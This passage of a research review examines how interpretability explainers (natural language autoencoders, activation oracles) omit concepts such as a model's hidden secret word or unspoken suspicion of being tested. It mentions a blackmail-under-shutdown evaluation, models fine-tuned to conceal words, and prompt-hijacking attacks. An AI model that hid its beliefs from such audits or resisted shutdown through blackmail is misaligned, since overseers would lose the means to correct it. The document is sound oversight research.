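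Injected concepts are probably easier to report than natural ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, so if the two are at right angles, the concept accounts for half the squared length of their sum. Few concepts that a model represents while reading ordinary text are likely to be that prominent. Failing to report such a strong signal is therefore a serious readout gap, but an NLA that reports it may still leave out concepts that the model represents faintly.

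### Models with a secret word

Fine-tuning can give a model a concept that it uses in its own computation. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 published versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and ran 100 prompts on each. A model that gives good hints about "moon" must represent the word somewhere, but not necessarily in the activation that the tester has chosen. Their NLA mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, so an explanation of a later token's activation may be accurate even if it omits the word.

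*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests more directly whether the word is in the activations. Its 20 fine-tuned models, also based on Qwen3-8B, each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Half of them give hints about the word, and the other half refuse attempts to extract it. A linear probe had to identify the hidden word, or recognise the unmodified model, from the average activation over a reply. Chance was 16.7%, and the probe scored above 98% at all three layers tested and with every type of prompt, including unrelated ones such as arithmetic questions.

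The paper warns that this score may not show that the probe detects the word. There were only four fine-tuned models for each word, and activations from the same model appeared in both the training and test folds, so the probe could have learned to recognise individual models instead. Probes trained on one group of models also worked well on others, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The training data for the strict models included the hint conversations used for the cooperative ones, and the probes might have detected a trace of those conversations in both groups. A better test would hold out entire models, ideally ones trained on different data.

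The vocabulary readout avoids this problem because it isn't trained on the labels. It subtracts the unmodified model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's average for the same kind of prompt, then applies the output layer to the difference. The hidden word ranked very high when cooperative models were giving hints, and it could still be read out when the prompt told them to think about the word silently. For refusals and unrelated prompts, some results were close to those for shuffled labels. The evidence that the word itself is present is therefore strong for hints and much weaker for arithmetic, even though the probes scored almost perfectly on both.

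The paper then tested several oracles on the activations. For cooperative models fine-tuned only on Taboo data, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the exact secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word only 35%. The 94% result is evidence that the word is in the activations, since that oracle had no other source of information. Hints could have revealed the word, so one condition used fixed replies such as "I understand", and recovery from the cooperative models was still strong.

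The word also seems to be present inside the oracles that fail to report it. When the oracle trained on a "leaf" model was given activations from hints, a probe on one of the oracle's late layers identified the subject's hidden word 93% of the time, against 20% for chance. But in that oracle's vocabulary readout for the cooperative "leaf" model, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 for the oracle trained on the unmodified model. These oracle probes also used folds that mixed activations from the same models, so the caveat applies to them too. The readout gap is well supported overall, but the evidence comes from one preprint, one 8-billion-parameter model and five words.

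### Synthetic texts with known facts

With synthetic data, a tester knows exactly which facts the model has read at each point. Each of Dingeto's marketplace stories has a customer, a shop, an item, a payment method and an outcome, chosen from lists of 6 to 20 values and inserted into one of two templates. Dingeto trained small eight-layer models on 120,000 stories and took an activation from the fourth layer when the model had read the customer, shop and item but not yet the payment method or outcome.

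Because the values are random and the payment and outcome come later, any statement about either is a guess, and a correct explanation mentions neither. Measuring the false-mention rate requires cases where a concept is certain to be absent, and few other designs provide them.

Facts that came before are less certain to be present in the activation, so Dingeto still needed a probe for them. For the partly retained facts, the probe scored 55–72% and the verbalizer 15–26%, a readout gap of 29 to 57 percentage points. Random guessing among the values would give 5–10%. It is unclear whether the facts the probe missed were lost or encoded in a way that it couldn't read. Even when a fact was fully decodable, the share of true statements varied from 44% to 96% between training runs.

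These are average rates, and a tester who wants to identify individual failures needs a stricter standard. In a second set of stories, Dingeto flagged a statement only when a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. All 27 flags were correct, but the verbalizer had made 733 false statements about facts that the activation could have held. The probe's confidence was too low to judge 63% of the statements about such facts. The same threshold would work for omissions, and it would similarly produce reliable flags but few of them.

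A probe also outperformed the verbalizer on real text. Dingeto fine-tuned the small language model Pythia-160M so that a chosen set of common words stayed decodable from its activations. When the probe and the verbalizer found the same share of the words present, about 80% of the probe's answers were correct, compared with 44–63% of the verbalizer's.

### Decodable and used

All of these methods can show that information is available without showing that the model uses it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) measured the difference with sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who will leave. A model that picks the nearest noun will wrongly answer Mary. On sentences of this type, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered correctly 25.0% of the time, while chance was 50%. The vocabulary readout reached 66.7% and a linear probe 90.3%. The probe's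 figure is somewhat optimistic because the benchmark has only 48 sentences, half of them of this type, and the figure is the best across many layers and combinations of token positions. The gap is still large. On a paraphrasing task, the much bigger Qwen3-14B scored 58.3%, compared with 100% for the probe.

An explanation that doesn't mention that John will leave omits something the activation encodes. But that fact is not why the model answered "Mary", so an auditor who wants to know the reason would find an explanation that described the nearest-noun shortcut more useful. Dingeto found an even clearer difference between what can be decoded and what affects behaviour. Facts that training had made decodable could be almost irrelevant to behaviour, and patching the activation changed behaviour by only about 0.003.

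To show use, a tester has to intervene. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 for the concept, the tester can remove it from the activation and let the model continue:

$$h' = h - (h^\top v)\,v$$

The tester then removes a random direction instead and compares the model's behaviour in the two runs. If only removing the concept's direction changes the behaviour, and the change is the one expected from losing that concept, the activation encoded the concept and the model used it. Replacing Claude's Texas feature with one for California is a test of this kind. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the concept at another position or in another direction.

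Changing the input instead gives weaker evidence about what the activation encodes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly once they removed the square. They collected 438 such cases and 438 in which the model gave the same wrong answer either way. The comparison shows that the square caused the errors in the first group, but not that the activation at the square encodes the fact that the model will be swayed. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations carry little such information, so an NLA may leave out the influence because the activation doesn't encode it.

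### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the tester can change. With a fixed model and read-only access, the best option is a probe trained with closely matched negative examples. If labels apply to whole documents, templates or fine-tuned models, for example, each of these should stay within one fold. The tester should count a concept as present only when the probe is confident. A tester who can write to the activations should inject concept vectors that visibly steer the model, at several strengths, and run the same documents without them to measure false mentions. If fine-tuning is possible, secret words provide concepts that the model itself uses, but the tester needs several models per word and should hold some out. A tester who can train the target model from scratch should use synthetic texts, because the tester then also knows for certain when a concept is absent.

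To claim that the explanation left out something that drove the model's behaviour, the tester should also run a causal test at the same layer and token that the verbalizer reads. If no method clearly shows whether a concept is present, the tester should treat its presence as unknown and exclude it from the omission rate.

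## Scoring whether an explanation mentions the concept

Once a tester knows which activations encode a concept, they must decide whether each explanation conveys it. That verdict can depend on the scoring rule, how many explanations count towards it, and which tokens those explanations come from. The measured omission rate can therefore change by tens of percentage points even if the verbalizer stays the same.

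### Four scoring rules

String matching counts a mention when the explanation contains the concept's name or another word on a fixed list. A model judge reads the explanation and applies a written rubric. In a guessing test, a reader who hasn't been told the concept guesses a few likely concepts from the explanation. In a forced-choice test, the reader picks from a list that includes the correct concept.

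Suppose a verbalizer writes: "Playful quiz about objects in the night sky. The clue describes a pale disc that waxes and wanes and pulls the tides. The answer is not a planet." The rules would probably give these verdicts for four concepts:

| Concept | String matching | Judge who accepts clear hints | Reader with three guesses | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (hinted at) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, against "flag" |
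| Planet (negated) | Yes | Depends on the rubric | No | No, against "comet" |
| Humour (near-synonym "playful") | No | Yes | No | Yes, against "grief" |
| Crescent moon (the text is broader) | No | Depends on the rubric | No | Yes against "flag", a coin toss against "full moon" |

String matching also produces both false negatives and false positives on real explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign that the model suspects a test, because GPQA is a benchmark, but they don't count "careful evaluation of multiple sources". A search for "test" or "evaluation" would miss the first and wrongly count the second.

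String matching is better suited to secret words. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared it with a judge on Taboo models whose secret word was "moon", "ship" or "snow". The judge accepted 98% of the explanations that contained the secret word. Of all the explanations the judge accepted, 88–93% contained the word. The other accepted explanations presumably only hinted at it, since the judge was asked to accept any explanation that named, hinted at or related to the word.

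The judge needs a clear rubric for what counts as a mention. For injected concepts, Bazzani and Mossing have the judge accept synonyms, close variants and "clear semantic pulls", but reject a single incidental use of a common word in an unrelated sense. Their rubric doesn't cover negation, and whether a denial should count as a mention depends on the concept. If the concept is a topic, "not a planet" is a mention because it refers to planets. If the concept is a belief, such as "the model suspects a test", an explanation that the model sees nothing suspicious means the opposite and should count as an omission.

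A tester can also score explicit and implied mentions separately. When Bazzani and Mossing's judge checks for a writer's age or first language, it labels each verdict explicit or implied, and explicit claims override implied ones when they conflict. Reporting both rates shows how much of the score depends on the reader's inferences.

The guessing test doesn't use a rubric. For secret words, Bazzani and Mossing have Claude Opus 4.8 guess three words from each explanation and count a success if any of them matches, ignoring case and endings such as "-ing". The score reflects the reader's inference as well as the text, since a reader can sometimes infer a concept from the surrounding topic alone. The test also suits only concepts that dominate the explanation, so it would miss "humour" in the quiz example because no reader would choose it as a guess.

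Forced choice is the most lenient rule, and its result depends on the alternatives. A tester can also apply it to the explainer instead of a reader. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had four oracles name the secret word in free text, then scored each of the 20 possible words by the probability that the oracle gave it as an answer. With forced choice, accuracy rose from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles often wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", and in 32–48% of these cases forced choice gave the right word, compared with 5% by chance. Torrielli and colleagues favour the explanation that generic words take probability away from the secret word.

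The forced choice shows that the oracle had information that its explanation left out, but an auditor who read "password" would still have missed the word. The omission rate should therefore be calculated from the free text. Reporting the forced-choice score as well shows how many of the omissions are readout gaps.

### Checking the judge

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to grade reports by automated auditors. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, tuned the rubric until the model's grades matched theirs, and then froze it. This is a sensible way to write a rubric, but estimating the grader's accuracy requires new examples, because the researchers fitted the rubric to those 22 reports.

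A judge's overall agreement with human graders can also be misleading when mentions are rare. If 5% of explanations mention the concept, a judge that always answers "No" agrees with a perfect human grader 95% of the time but misses every mention. A tester should report the judge's sensitivity (the share of real mentions it accepts) and its false-positive rate separately. The hand-graded set needs enough real mentions to measure sensitivity.

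Running the judge on cases without the concept can expose a bad question. In the token study, Torrielli and colleagues asked whether explanations showed the model obeying an instruction from the input instead of doing its own task. On Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that try to hijack a model, the judge answered "Yes" for 68–86% of tokens, and more often when the attack failed than when it succeeded. The prompts told the model to protect an access code, so an explanation of a model following that instruction also qualified for a "Yes". On another dataset, where the question was about instructions hidden in data, the judge answered "Yes" 13 to 66 times as often inside the hidden instruction as elsewhere in the same message.

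Scoring also needs a rule for when the judge refuses to answer. Bazzani and Mossing used another model to judge the roughly 4% of explanations of injected concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge. The token study counts every answer that doesn't begin with "y" as "No", so it would score a refusal as an omission.

### Pooling over samples and tokens

Verbalizers usually sample their text, and auditors read explanations of many tokens, so a tester has to decide how to combine them. A common choice is to count the concept as mentioned if any of $k$ explanations mentions it. If each one does so independently with probability $p$, then

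$$P(\text{at least one mention in } k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

False mentions also accumulate as more explanations are sampled. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal that Qwen3-8B has made up a fact. The judge scored each explanation from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a hit. About 1% of explanations from honest transcripts were hits. They sampled 48 explanations per case and reported the share that were hits, which keeps the false-positive rate at about 1%. If they had instead flagged every transcript with at least one hit, they would have flagged about 38% of the honest ones, assuming independent errors.

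The guess-corrected mention rate takes this into account. If $H$ is the mention rate when the concept is present and $F$ the rate when it is absent, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{H - F}{1 - F}$$

An explainer that ignores the activation has $H = F$ and scores 0 for any $k$, but the corrected rate for an explainer that uses the activation still rises with $k$. If $H$ is 10% and $F$ is 1% for a single explanation, the corrected rate is 9% for one explanation, 61% for ten and 99% for fifty. Omission rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same $k$ and the same way of pooling. These differ even within Bazzani and Mossing's study. The secret-word test uses one explanation per prompt, while a test on mathematics problems counts a success if any of five explanations describes a plausible method.

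Real samples are far from independent, so the formula overstates the benefit of more sampling. When Torrielli and colleagues drew twenty answers per question from their oracles, in 44–64% of cases none of the twenty named the secret word. That figure would have been 12% if each answer had an independent 10% chance of naming it. For many activations, the oracle's free-text answers would probably have kept missing the word however many were sampled.

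### The evaluation-awareness measure

The best-known pooled measure comes from the original NLA paper, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without saying so. For each transcript, they generated explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls. A judge then decided whether each explanation showed awareness of being tested. They labeled the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations did.

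The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a benchmark or a test from those that only describe the task's format. For example, "Indian chemistry exam format" doesn't count, because a real student could ask such a question. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the judge agreed with them 97% of the time.

A 3% error rate would be far too high for this way of pooling, because if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of explanations independently, 78% of transcripts with no awareness would contain at least one flag. But the judge flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), which corresponds to a false-positive rate below 0.1% per explanation. The hand-graded set presumably contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations reflected the topic of the conversation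 rather than a belief about the model's own situation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed suspicion. But with 50 transcripts, a 95% interval for the noise floor runs from about 1% to 14%. A score of 7% is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary use, while a score of 40% is well above the interval.

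The measure also misses clear cases of awareness. One evaluation tests whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In this evaluation, the explanations revealed awareness less often than the model's own written text did. This is partly because the explanations cover only a sample of tokens, and the remark about a test takes up a small part of a response that runs to several thousand tokens. If the remark covered 1% of the response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it 61% of the time.

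But even the explanations of tokens right next to the remark didn't express awareness, so sampling is only part of the problem, and reading more tokens would not fix the rest. The scores alone can't show whether the activations at those tokens lacked the awareness or the explanations left it out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons. They have some evidence for that use. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested, and rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic never raised it, though several of the differences were within the noise. Comparisons can still mislead if response lengths differ. Fifty tokens cover a quarter of a 200-token answer but only 1% of a 5,000-token one, so a brief sign of awareness is much easier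 to find in the shorter answer.

### How token position changes the verdict

In their token study, Torrielli and colleagues measured this effect by explaining every token. They applied the released NLAs for four models to Taboo versions of those models, and 14–27% of the explanations stated the secret word. A tester who explained one random token per transcript would therefore report an omission rate of 73–86%, while one who read every explanation would report a much lower rate for the same verbalizer and transcripts.

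The share of explanations judged relevant can vary widely with the rule used to choose the token. For Llama-3.3-70B, the judge accepted 16% of all explanations as relevant to the secret word. When Torrielli and colleagues picked one token per transcript by the activation statistic that best predicted relevance overall, none of the explanations was relevant. The statistic tended to select tokens such as the first one, whose activations have a few extremely large components and contain little information about the particular text. When they instead used a simple classifier given only each token's position in the chat, 96% were relevant. On the other three models, between 33% and 54% of the explanations chosen by that classifier were relevant.

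The best position also differs between models. Gemma-3-27B's explanations contained the word for 24% of tokens in the user's message and 28% in the reply, while Llama-3.3-70B's contained it for 21% and 15%, respectively. Testers commonly read only the last token before the answer, which may be a good position for one model but a poor one for another.

Explaining a few well-chosen tokens can succeed nearly as often as explaining all of them. In the secret-word transcripts, explaining the top 5% of tokens, usually three to five, gave 96% of the success rate from explaining every token, compared with 59% for random tokens. But when success required three relevant explanations instead of one, the 96% fell to 57%.

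Pooling over all tokens is only safe if false mentions are rare. For Gemma-3-27B, one of the 5,531 explanations named a word from a different fine-tuned model, so pooling would produce a false mention in at most one of the 96 transcripts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 1.9%, or about 140 explanations, so pooling could produce false mentions in most of the transcripts. These figures come from one study with one judge, no human check and a single explanation per token.

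### Generic answers and an oracle's confidence

Some explanations are too vague for any rule to score. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle study reports that in an earlier test of released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

Generic answers should stay in the denominator of the omission rate. Suppose 100 activations encode a concept, and an oracle states it for 30, gives a wrong answer for 20 and says something generic for 50. The omission rate is 70%. If the tester discards the generic answers, the rate drops to 40%, so an oracle could improve its score by giving more generic answers when it is unsure. Measures of accuracy often discard these answers. For example, Bazzani and Mossing's claim accuracy is the share of correct claims among those that the judge could mark as correct or incorrect. This is reasonable for measuring false claims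 but doesn't measure omissions.

In one of their examples, the source text announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline NLA mentions UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA that they penalised for false claims throughout training describes an academic event involving Korean language or culture. The vaguer explanation has fewer errors, but neither mentions Cornell. Scoring generic answers separately from mentions and wrong answers distinguishes these two kinds of omission.

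Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help a tester decide which answers to trust. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Across the four oracles, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.40 and 0.53, which is near or below chance. Agreement among twenty sampled answers did much better, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89, and ten samples gave most of the benefit. The probabilities from the forced choice did best, at 0.92 to 0.96.

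For omission testing, low agreement is a reason to treat "No" or a generic answer as "unknown" instead of "absent". High agreement is weaker evidence for "absent", since an oracle can repeat the same generic word twenty times. The forced choice needs a list of candidates. A tester who planted the concept always has one, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually doesn't, so a good forced-choice score in testing does little to predict what free text will reveal in an audit. All four oracles also came from the same training recipe, and the confidence results cover only secret words.

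### Statistical design

To compare two verbalizers, a tester should run both on the same activations. Suppose the first mentions the concept for 80 of 200 activations and the second for 100, a difference of 10 percentage points, and both mention it for 75. If the tester treats the two sets of results as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the result is borderline. If the tester pairs the results by activation, the difference comes only from the 30 activations on which the verbalizers disagree. The second alone mentions the concept for 25 of these and the first alone for 5, which gives a margin of about 5 points.

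Tokens from one document aren't independent, so the tester should resample whole documents when computing a confidence interval. In the token study, the explanations for the Qwen2.5-7B models stated the secret word for 19.8% of 7,310 tokens. Treating the tokens as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Torrielli and colleagues resampled the 96 transcripts instead and got an interval from 17.0% to 22.7%, about three times as wide. This interval applies to new transcripts with the same three secret words, not to new secret words.

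Results can vary more between concepts than between documents. The oracle study has 6,000 cases per method, but they come from only 20 secret words. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy ranged from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon", while on Gemma-3-27B "rock" was easier than "moon". Torrielli and colleagues therefore also resampled the words, prompts and questions together, and the main ranking of the confidence methods held in at least 98% of resamples. Claims about a training method also need several training runs. Bazzani and Mossing trained each NLA variant three times. Results on their test of made-up facts differed too much between runs, so they don't use it to compare variants.

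Several samples per activation show whether a verbalizer mentions a concept occasionally everywhere or reliably in some places and never in others. They are a poor substitute for more activations, though. With $n$ independent activations and $m$ samples for each, the variance of the average mention rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true mention rate between activations and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between samples from the same activation. Extra samples reduce only the second term.

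The judge's errors also belong in the interval. If the judge has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, and accepts a share $q$ of the explanations, the estimated true mention rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 30% of explanations, has a false-positive rate of 5%, and accepted 18 of the 20 real mentions in the hand-graded set. That is a sensitivity of 90%, which gives a true mention rate of 29%. But 18 out of 20 is compatible with a sensitivity from about 70% to 97%, which puts the true rate between 27% and 38% before any other source of error. To include this uncertainty, the tester can resample the hand-graded set along with the documents and recompute $\hat p$ each time. The hand-graded set should include explanations from every verbalizer in the comparison, because the judge's error rates may differ between them, for instance if it accepts longer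 explanations more often.

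## What reconstruction scores say about missing concepts

A reconstruction score is convenient because it needs no labels, judge or list of concepts, but even a nearly exact reconstruction doesn't show that the text left little out. Although the reconstructor receives only the text, it consists of most of a language model, so it can supply a concept that the text never states. A concept can also contribute so little to the activation that leaving it out barely changes the score.

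### How little a missing concept can cost

Suppose activations vary in only four independent ways, with these shares of the total variance:

| What varies | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Topic | 60% |
| Format and register | 25% |
| The last few words | 14% |
| Whether the model suspects a test | 1% |

An explanation that perfectly conveys the topic, the format and the last few words but omits the suspicion can reach an FVE of 0.99. One that conveys the topic, the format and the suspicion but omits the last few words can reach only 0.86. Training therefore favors the first explanation, even though an auditor would prefer the second. A real NLA with an FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so it could miss 25 concepts that each account for as much variance as the suspicion.

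A concept that accounts for little of the variance can still be easy to detect. A probe's accuracy depends on how far the concept shifts the activation relative to other variation along the same direction, whereas its effect on FVE depends on the variation in all directions. Suppose the total variance is 0.5, and a suspicion that is present half the time shifts the activation by 0.14 along its own direction. This adds a variance of 0.14²/4, or about 0.005, which is 1% of the total. If other variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.02, the average activations with and without the suspicion are seven standard deviations apart, and a probe would make almost no errors.

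Omitting a rare concept lowers the reconstruction score even less. If the suspicion is present in only 2% of activations, its share of the variance falls to about 0.08%, so an NLA that never mentioned it would lose 0.0008 of FVE. If training also penalised length, leaving it out could raise the reward.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the same effect in sparse autoencoders. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, because a few components take enormous values at some tokens. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. When an autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly and that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the rest is larger than the reported one by a factor of

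$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on the models they measured. The 33% figure may not apply to NLAs, which rescale every activation to length 1. Delisle and Tan found that normalisation greatly reduced the problem in some published autoencoders.

A tester who has a direction $v$ for the concept can compute the score along that direction alone:

$$\mathrm{FVE}_v = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^\top(h-\hat h))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^\top(h-\bar h))^2\right]}$$

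In the four-way example, this would be 0 for the explanation that omits the suspicion, even though the overall FVE is 0.99.

Some information is worth nothing at all to the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues show that, for vectors of length 1, the lowest expected loss after reading a text $z$ is

$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2-2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\big\|$$

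In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the expected loss with no text is 2. A text that narrows this to "right or up" rules out half the possibilities and lowers the loss to 0.59. A text that narrows it to "right or left" also rules out half, but the loss stays at 2 because right and left average to zero.

### Concepts the reconstructor supplies itself

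An explanation might quote a prompt that made the target model represent that it was being tested, without ever stating that concept. The reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target model, so it may form the same representation when it processes the quotation. The rebuilt activation would then contain the concept, and $\mathrm{FVE}_v$ would be high. An explanation could therefore reach an FVE of 1 and still omit the concept an auditor is looking for.

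In an informal follow-up to the Carthage study, posted in a forum discussion, the experimenter trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the input instead of describing the activation. After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the real tokens, which is higher than most finished NLAs score. The verbalizer was bad at producing those tokens, so the full round trip scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA. After reinforcement learning, the quoting NLA reached 0.67, indistinguishable from the ordinary one.

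The NLA's explanations were invented passages in the style of the source. In one source text, a web development company warns a television network about a dishonest competitor. The NLA wrote about a consultant who helps a client find a reputable developer, which got the details wrong but the gist and the last word right. For a passage from Aristophanes, it got the theme wrong but matched the tone and repeated the closing phrase. The experimenter called this a quick experiment and had little confidence in the exact numbers. Still, passages like these have no natural place for a statement such as "the model suspects a test", and leaving it out did not lower the score.

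Another experiment in the Carthage study suggests that most of the score comes from describing the end of the input. An NLA whose warm-start summaries kept only the final paragraph, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. The other paragraphs, where an auditor would look for the model's plans or beliefs, added little to the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the term "input inversion" for copying the context. They see some of it in their own NLAs, which sometimes quote sentences verbatim. The token limit rules out complete copying, but they expect that stronger optimisation could produce more copying.

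A low score isn't good evidence of omission either. Dingeto gave the reconstructor of a released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA the original input instead of an explanation. The input contains everything the model had read, but it scored only 0.27 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.84 for the NLA's explanation. Dingeto attributes part of this gap, but not most of it, to the reconstructor having specialised in explanations. Specialisation may matter more than that, because in the quoting experiment, a reconstructor trained on quotations rebuilt activations from them very well.

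### Deleting a claim

Researchers have also used the reconstructor to test individual claims. The simplest test is to delete one claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for explanations from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims and check them against the source text. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

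Deleting a claim from an explanation can help estimate how much omitting a concept affects the reconstruction, but it can't detect an omission, because there is no claim to delete. One sampled explanation of an activation may mention a concept that another leaves out. If deleting the mention from the first barely changes the reconstruction, training did little to reward the verbalizer for including the concept, so its absence from the second is weak evidence that the activation doesn't encode it. The estimate will be too low if another sentence in the first explanation conveys the same concept.

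### Flipping a claim

Dingeto replaced each claim with a false alternative, which keeps the length and structure of the text nearly constant. The normalised score for these tests is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

where the cosine is computed after centring the activations, and $c_0$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from unrelated texts. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grounding of a claim is the drop in $\tilde r$ when the claim is flipped:

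$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

The released Qwen-2.5-7B NLA had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). The explanations were good enough to rebuild the activations, but the reconstruction hardly depended on any one specific claim.

The test's results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One model Dingeto tried for writing the flips changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time. Most of its faulty edits also rewrote surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The final audit used a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

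Dingeto describes the 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual facts. A calculation shows how insensitive it can be. Suppose the score is 0.84, and a correctly stated fact accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length after centring. Even if the reconstructor rebuilds that part perfectly, the changes in score are small:

| Edit | Drop in score |
|---|---|
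| Delete the fact | 0.006 |
| Replace it with an alternative in an unrelated direction | 0.012 |
| Replace it with one in the exact opposite direction | 0.024 |

In Dingeto's noise estimate, 95% of flips that carried no real signal changed the score by less than 0.017. Only the last of the three edits would exceed that amount, and none would count as grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The flip test could therefore label a claim ungrounded even if the activation encodes the fact and the explanation states it correctly.

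In a related test on random samples from the same NLA, Dingeto also found that about 75% of claims were false. Replacing one false claim with another shouldn't make the reconstruction much worse, so grounding can't be near 100%. But even if every grounded claim were true, only about 8% of the true claims would be grounded.

Like deletion, the flip test covers only claims that the explanation makes, so it can't find an omission. It can help explain one, because leaving out facts that barely affect the reconstruction barely lowers the score.

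### Telling a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï used similar edits to separate identification (matching an explanation to its activation) from discrimination (choosing the true explanation of that activation over a similar false one).

The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations. Denamganaï passed each candidate text through the reconstructor and ranked the candidates by how close the reconstructed activation was to the real one. This method gives the NLA an advantage over any human reader, because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer and the ranking uses the real activation.

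The original explanation scored better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than versions with one claim changed in only 60.2% of comparisons. The 95% interval for that result, which comes from 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with chance (50%). One of these versions changed "trademark" to "copyright" and kept the explanation's other eight claims. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction's angle from the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 1.78 degrees for light paraphrases that kept every claim and 23.86 degrees for explanations of other activations.

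Denamganaï expected fluent false versions to be harder to reject than versions with the same number of mechanically swapped words, but they were easier to reject. The original won 56–64% of comparisons against the fluent false versions and about 50% against versions with single-word mechanical swaps. The reconstructor therefore seems to respond slightly to changes in meaning, although the statistical evidence is weak (p-values from 0.048 to 0.096).

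These line-ups assume that the original explanation is true, but it often isn't. For a released NLA that explains the same target model, the judge used by Lek and colleagues rated 92.6% of the claims as contradicted or unsupported. So some of Denamganaï's comparisons are probably between two false claims, and a good reconstructor should favour neither. The 60.2% figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor identifies true claims.

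The 320 wins are no evidence against omission, because an explanation can match its activation by conveying the topic, the format and the last few words while leaving out the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The rewritten versions don't test for omission either, because each one contradicts something in the original explanation.

### Appending the missing concept

To test an omission with a reconstructor, a tester has to add the concept. Suppose an explanation $z$ doesn't mention a test. The tester appends "The model suspects a test" ($c$) to one copy and a matched alternative, such as "The model trusts the user" ($c'$), to another. The difference between the scores is

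$$A(c) = \tilde r(z+c)-\tilde r(z+c')$$

If adding the true concept to the explanation reliably improves the reconstruction more than adding alternatives does, the activation probably encodes that concept and the original explanation didn't fully convey it. The alternatives serve as a control because any extra sentence can shift the reconstruction, whatever its content.

When adding a concept to an explanation does not improve the score, we can conclude very little. Dingeto ran a control with activations known to encode a certain topic, appending candidate topics to the explanations and ranking them by the resulting score. This recovered the known topic only 28% of the time. If other concepts behaved the same way, the test would miss 72% of the concepts that activations encode. Part of the failure may be that the original explanations already conveyed the topic, so repeating it added little.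 The effect is also small. In the earlier calculation, adding a correct fact worth 1% of the squared length would raise a score of 0.84 by only 0.006.

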